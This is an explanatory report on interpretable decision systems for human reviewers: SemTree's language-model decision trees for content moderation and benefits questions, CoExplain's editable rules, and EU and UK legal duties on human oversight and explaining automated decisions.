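The weighted average entropy is 0.61, so the information gain is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. If the language model had to answer "no" whenever the listing didn't include the answer, the No group would contain 70 listings, 47 of them violations, and the gain would fall to 0.22. Keeping a separate Unknown group also lets the platform send its 30 listings to a moderator instead of guessing.

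### The seaweed-calcium listing

Gao, Ding and Sun tested SemTree on Chinese shopping listings, using a six-clause policy on products that claim to increase height. The first clause prohibits explicit claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns the development of minors. SemTree represents this clause with two nodes, one for the claim and one for the exemption.

One listing advertised a "best-selling height-growth artifact: imported seaweed calcium with magnesium and zinc". The answer at the claim node was yes, which is right. The answer at the exemption node was also yes, with a probability of only 0.51, although the listing mentions no child, teenager or age. The system therefore did not report a violation of the first clause. It wrongly reported a violation of a different clause.

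A reviewer opens the exemption node, changes the answer to no and copies as evidence the phrase that makes the claim. SemTree then reruns the tree with the corrected answer and reports the violation of the first clause. The results for the other five clauses don't change, so the wrong report remains for the reviewer to examine next. The system saves the correction with the case, the node, the version of the rule and the reviewer's identity. Developers can use it to retrain the model that answers the questions.

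Because the two nodes come straight from the clause, correct answers to both settle the decision.

Gao, Ding and Sun compared the two nodes with a single question covering the whole clause, on 65 listings of which 18 broke it.

| | Violations found | Wrong flags | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Claim node, then exemption node | 15 | 5 | 3 |

The extra node cut wrong flags from 24 to 5, but it also removed the flags from three real violations. Moderators who review only flagged listings could miss these. The seaweed listing would have reached them only because it was wrongly flagged under another clause. The comparison is small and tested only one wording of the single question, and a better wording might have avoided some of the 24 wrong flags.

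### Fitting the tree to the model that answers

SemTree's larger trees are built from data, like ordinary decision trees. Gao, Ding and Sun tested these trees on 8,276 cases in which a person asks whether a written rule, such as one about benefits, applies to them. The possible decisions are yes, no, irrelevant, and a request for more information. The same language model, JEV, answered the questions in every row.

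| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JEV makes the decision directly | 68.23% |
| Tree built for a different model | 47.87% |
| Tree built on JEV's answers | 64.39% |
| Same, after a round of new questions | 67.70% |

The final tree used about three questions per case and was half a percentage point less accurate than the direct decision, a difference of 44 cases. At least on this task, a platform would therefore give up very little accuracy to get a readable path.

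Reusing the tree built for another model failed because the two models answered the same questions very differently. On one question, asked about the same 5,243 cases, the other model answered yes 199 times and never answered Unknown, while JEV answered yes 2,156 times and Unknown 1,244 times. The reused tree also drew on a different set of questions, which may account for some of the gap. A platform that replaces its language model should expect to rebuild the tree, and its moderators would have to learn new paths.

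After seeing the tree's errors, a language model wrote a round of new questions, which corrected 975 decisions but made 701 correct ones wrong. Gao, Ding and Sun also trained a language model to edit trees by itself. In its best session, this model raised accuracy on 349 development cases from 64.47% to 73.35%.

Fitting the tree to the model's answers may make reviewers' corrections less effective. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts worked less well when the second part of the network had learned from estimated concepts. A SemTree fitted to JEV's answers could have the same problem when a person supplies the true answer at one node and JEV's answers remain at the others. Gao, Ding and Sun report the system's accuracy after retraining, but not how often correcting a single answer leads to the right decision.

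### Reading a path correctly

In one of the benefits cases, a rule says that people new to tax credits need to order a claim form. A user asks whether they need to order one, but says only where they live. The path, with the questions reworded, is:

| Question | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user shown that they meet a condition of the rule? | Unknown | 0.94 |
| Are they asking about something the rule covers? | Yes | 0.90 |
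| Have they said that they fail the condition? | Unknown | 0.79 |

The decision to ask for more information is sensible, but the third question had no effect on it because all three answers lead to the same decision at that point in the tree. A benefits officer who corrected that answer would not change the decision. Two nodes like this came up in 1,786 of the 8,276 cases. Gao, Ding and Sun point out that a reviewer can find these nodes in the tree and remove them without changing any decision, but someone who sees only the path can't identify them.

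The tree's prediction can also be unreliable when every answer on the path to it is right. A fitted tree gives each leaf the most common label among its training cases. One node checks whether a rule lists alternative conditions, any of which would be enough. If it does, the tree predicts that more information is needed, which was right in only 403 of 688 test cases (58.6%). An officer could agree with every answer on such a path and still have good reason to doubt the decision. The screen should therefore show how often each leaf is right and mark the answers that could change the outcome.

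### CoExplain: rewriting the rules

Correcting a node in SemTree immediately changes one decision. CoExplain, by Chen and colleagues, turns an edited tree back into a neural network, so an edit changes the model for every case. It works with tables of meaningful features, not raw text or images.

In the user study, the tree that CoExplain extracted from the network had a fidelity of about 97%. When a user rewrites the tree, the system builds a new network with the same logic. Each test, such as "amount above £500", becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for true and one for false. To combine two tests with "and", the network calculates

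max(0, p + q − 1)

where *p* and *q* are close to 1 if a test is clearly true and close to 0 if it is clearly false. For "new device and foreign merchant", the result is 1 when both are true and 0 when only one is. For "or", the network adds the values and caps the total at 1.

The network can then learn from data. The user decides whether training may change only the thresholds or also the order and choice of questions. Training minimises

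error on the data + λ₁ · difference from the user's predictions + λ₂ · difference from the user's tree

and the user sets the two weights with sliders. Afterwards, CoExplain extracts a new tree for the user to inspect.

The 43 participants in the user study worked on tasks about incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions.

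| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's output: incomes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the model's output: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the model's output: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like the participants' guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
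| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who could edit the rules predicted the model's decisions much better than people who could only read them, partly because the editors were predicting the output of rules they had written. Chen and colleagues had also deliberately given everyone guidelines that conflicted with the original model, and only participants who could edit the rules could remove the conflict.

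The two accuracy rows show that editing made the model more accurate on data that matched the guidelines and less accurate on data like its original training data. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing lost on the latter. Whether a bank gains from its analysts' edits therefore depends on whether their rules describe incoming payments better than the old data does.

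### Inside each node

A clear path through the tree doesn't explain the smaller decisions made at each node. In the seaweed case, the path shows that the mistake occurred at the exemption node, but not why JEV classified the listing as being about minors. It may have associated calcium supplements with children. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can still hallucinate or give inconsistent answers within a tree. A post-hoc method such as LIME could highlight the words that affected one node's answer, but it would have its own limits.

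This opacity matters less when the reviewer can check the answer directly. A reviewer can check in a few seconds whether a short listing mentions a child, and doesn't need to know how the model got it wrong. Checking whether someone has shown that they meet a condition of a benefits rule takes more work, because the officer first has to find the conditions in the rule. Whether a scan shows a faint shadow may be as hard to judge as the diagnosis itself.

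Errors also accumulate along a path. If a path depends on *k* independent answers, each with the same chance *s* of being right, the chance that the whole path is right is *s* to the power *k*.

| Accuracy of each answer | 3 questions | 5 questions | 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

If a path through the tree has five questions, each answered correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, the whole path is correct only 77% of the time. A shorter path needs broader questions, which are harder to answer and to check. Splitting a decision into more steps therefore helps only if the individual steps become easy enough to make up for the larger number of them.

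The calculation can underestimate a tree's accuracy. Gao, Ding and Sun built another tree to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 types of request. Each message went through 7.7 questions on average, and about 6.2% of the answers on the tree's paths disagreed with the reference answers. If the errors were independent, only 61% of paths would be free of mistakes, yet the tree was right 82.0% of the time. The wrong answers were probably concentrated in a few difficult messages, and a tree fitted to a model's answers can also learn to allow for the model's regular mistakes.

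Of that tree's 553 wrong decisions, 542 had at least one disputed answer on the path. The researchers reviewed 122 disputed answers from the training messages and confirmed that 83 were the model's errors. Adjusting the cut-offs for yes answers had already raised accuracy to 84.8%, and retraining on the 83 corrections and rewording 14 questions raised it to 86.2%. These results are promising for maintaining a system. But the researchers found the disputed answers by comparing them with the known type of each message, whereas a reviewer with a new case has to find the wrong answer among seven or eight without that information. It makes sense to start at the top of the path, because an early mistake can lead to questions that don't apply to the case.

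### Which systems people have tested

Only the concept bottleneck models have been in the hands of people making the final decision.

| System | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck models (Furby and colleagues) | 12 doctors, 104 blackjack players | Made the final decision |
| Concept bottleneck models (Bogani and colleagues) | 705 online participants | Made the final decision |
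| Tree Prompting | None | – |
| ACT | None | – |
| SemTree | None | – |
| CoExplain | 43 people, mostly students | Predicted the model's output |

The 12 doctors are the only professionals in the table. The phishing study is probably the closest evidence for a moderator using SemTree, because its participants also read short texts and could check each concept against them. With SemTree, though, a moderator checks two or three questions in order instead of six concepts at once, and nobody has measured whether that makes a wrong answer easier to find.

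## What does the law require reviewers to be able to understand?

European law distinguishes the duty to equip a reviewer to oversee a system from the duty to explain a decision to the person it affects, though people often confuse the two. For example, a benefits officer might need to know that a classifier often misjudges self-employed claimants, while a rejected claimant needs to know which of their data led to the rejection. The reviewer's understanding also matters in determining whether the decision legally counts as automated.

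### Equipping the reviewer

The duty towards reviewers comes from the EU's AI Act, which sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

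- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Correct interpretation is a hard standard to meet with some explanations. An analyst might repeat the earlier mistake of subtracting the new device's attribution from the card payment's score. A bank that shows attributions without explaining them could therefore make correct interpretation harder. Article 14 doesn't require a particular format, such as charts. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account, so a calibrated score with clear instructions might be enough for some systems.

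Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch the system's errors. It requires suppliers to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but in many experiments people followed wrong outputs even when they had explanations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on suppliers, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the organisation using the system, not its supplier, usually decides how many cases an analyst must clear in an hour. Article 26 does require that organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

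These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 of the AI Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as some diagnostic software, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

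The bank's fraud classifier will probably stay outside Article 14 even then, because Annex III's creditworthiness entry excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 4, which the 2026 regulation softened, already gives the bank a more general duty to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy.

### Explaining the decision to the affected person

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether that included an explanation of an individual decision.

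A mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as too low. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

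The court suggested that an explanation could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the bank's classifier had automatically frozen the cardholder's account after the flagged payment, the bank might write: "We recorded your device as new and the merchant as foreign. From a device we knew, the payment would have passed."

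The first of those sentences may be more useful, because a cardholder who reads that the device was recorded as new can reply that it was not. As argued earlier, a counterfactual rarely shows that a decision was wrong.

The words "actually applied" also seem to require explanations to be faithful to how the classifier produced its score. A language model's plausible rationale would fall short if it cited reasons that played no part in the score. A surrogate model might also fall short if it tests the currency when the classifier uses the merchant's country. This is an inference from the wording, as the court did not rule on particular explanation methods. Companies can't avoid the duty simply by citing trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

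SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) compares the GDPR right with two newer laws that entitle people to explanations even when a human made the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers harmful decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An attribution alone wouldn't be enough if a benefits officer had also relied on an interview.

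The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. But the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The new consumer credit rules, by contrast, are already in effect. *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) required EU countries to apply them from 20 November 2026. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask the lender for human intervention. This includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

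In credit decisions, the two duties therefore overlap in practice. The loan officer who handles the request has to understand the assessment well enough to explain and reconsider it. That is difficult if the lender bought the score from an agency and knows little about how the agency calculated it.

### When a reviewer's part is enough

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Regulators do not accept that an organisation escapes these limits merely by having an employee approve each output. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) describes guidance from British and European regulators that reviewers must check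 a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

#### The SCHUFA judgment

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA had produced only the score, but the court held that calculating it was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

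The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. A score can therefore still be an automated decision when a loan officer can't see how it came about and nearly always follows it.

The judgment did not set a maximum agreement rate, and any fixed figure would be misleading. If a classifier is right in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it in only 1%. A reviewer who follows nearly every output may be checking each case and finding few errors, or may not be checking at all.

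An analyst who knows only the card payment's two features and its score has no better option than to uphold every such flag, which adds nothing to the classifier's decision. An analyst who can also open the login record and call the cardholder might uphold almost as many flags but change the outcome for the rest.

#### The UK rules

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful.

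Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. If the reviewer's part isn't meaningful, an organisation can usually still make the decision, but it must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Much stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A benefits office that uses such data might therefore be acting unlawfully if its reviewers only rubber-stamp the output.

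Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, proposes criteria for meaningful human involvement in a decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated March 2026). The table applies them to a bank that freezes accounts for suspected fraud, which the ICO says can be a significant decision. The examples on the right are not the ICO's.

| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | An analyst who would probably fall short |
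|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Sees the case a day after the system froze the account |
| Can influence the outcome | Can add a comment but not prevent the freeze |
| Has discretion and authority to change the decision | Must uphold every score above 0.9 |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Reads an uncalibrated 0.80 as an 80% chance of fraud |
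| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Sees the score but not the payment record |

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should record the reviewer's involvement. If analysts check one in 20 account freezes, the other 95% are still solely automated. The involvement must also come before the decision takes effect. If the system freezes an account immediately and an analyst reviews it the next morning, the original freeze was automated, even if the review is careful.

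An analyst who can't understand a score may have full authority to overrule it but no basis for doing so. The ICO similarly warns that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome. In its much simpler example of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The manager can check the times directly, but a fraud analyst can't check a learned score without knowing something about what it depends on.

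These criteria may change before the guidance is final. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November 2026, the ICO still listed a code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

#### Enforcement and reform

The largest recent penalty concerned a lack of human review, so it doesn't settle how much a reviewer must understand. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers. Uber's system had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and deactivated others because of low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber disputes this. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch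 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a compromise text circulating among member states in March appeared to drop this change. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

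### The choice of explanation

No provision in the table below requires LIME, SHAP, a heatmap or a decision tree. The provisions differ in whom they serve and whether they still apply when a reviewer makes the final decision.

| Rule | Who must be able to understand | Applies when a reviewer meaningfully decides? | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewer | Yes | The system's limits and how to interpret its output |
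| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Affected person | Generally no, though a bought-in score may itself count as a decision | How the system actually used the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer credit rules | Credit applicant | Yes | The logic, risks and effect of the automated processing |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Affected person | No | Information about the decision |

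Much of what a reviewer needs under Article 14 concerns the system as a whole, so training and documentation can provide it. The ICO's criterion on understanding also refers to training. A hospital might meet that criterion by teaching radiologists which kinds of scan its classifier handles badly, without showing a heatmap for each patient. The rights of affected people, by contrast, concern a particular decision, and a loan applicant can't learn from general documentation which income figure the lender used.

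A readable decision path could help with both duties. In the seaweed-calcium case, the path lets a moderator find which answer was wrong, and it would also let the platform tell the seller which clause it applied and why. It is unclear whether a court would also expect the platform to explain how the language model reached its answer at each node, because the CJEU asked for the principles "actually applied" but also for an explanation that people can easily understand.
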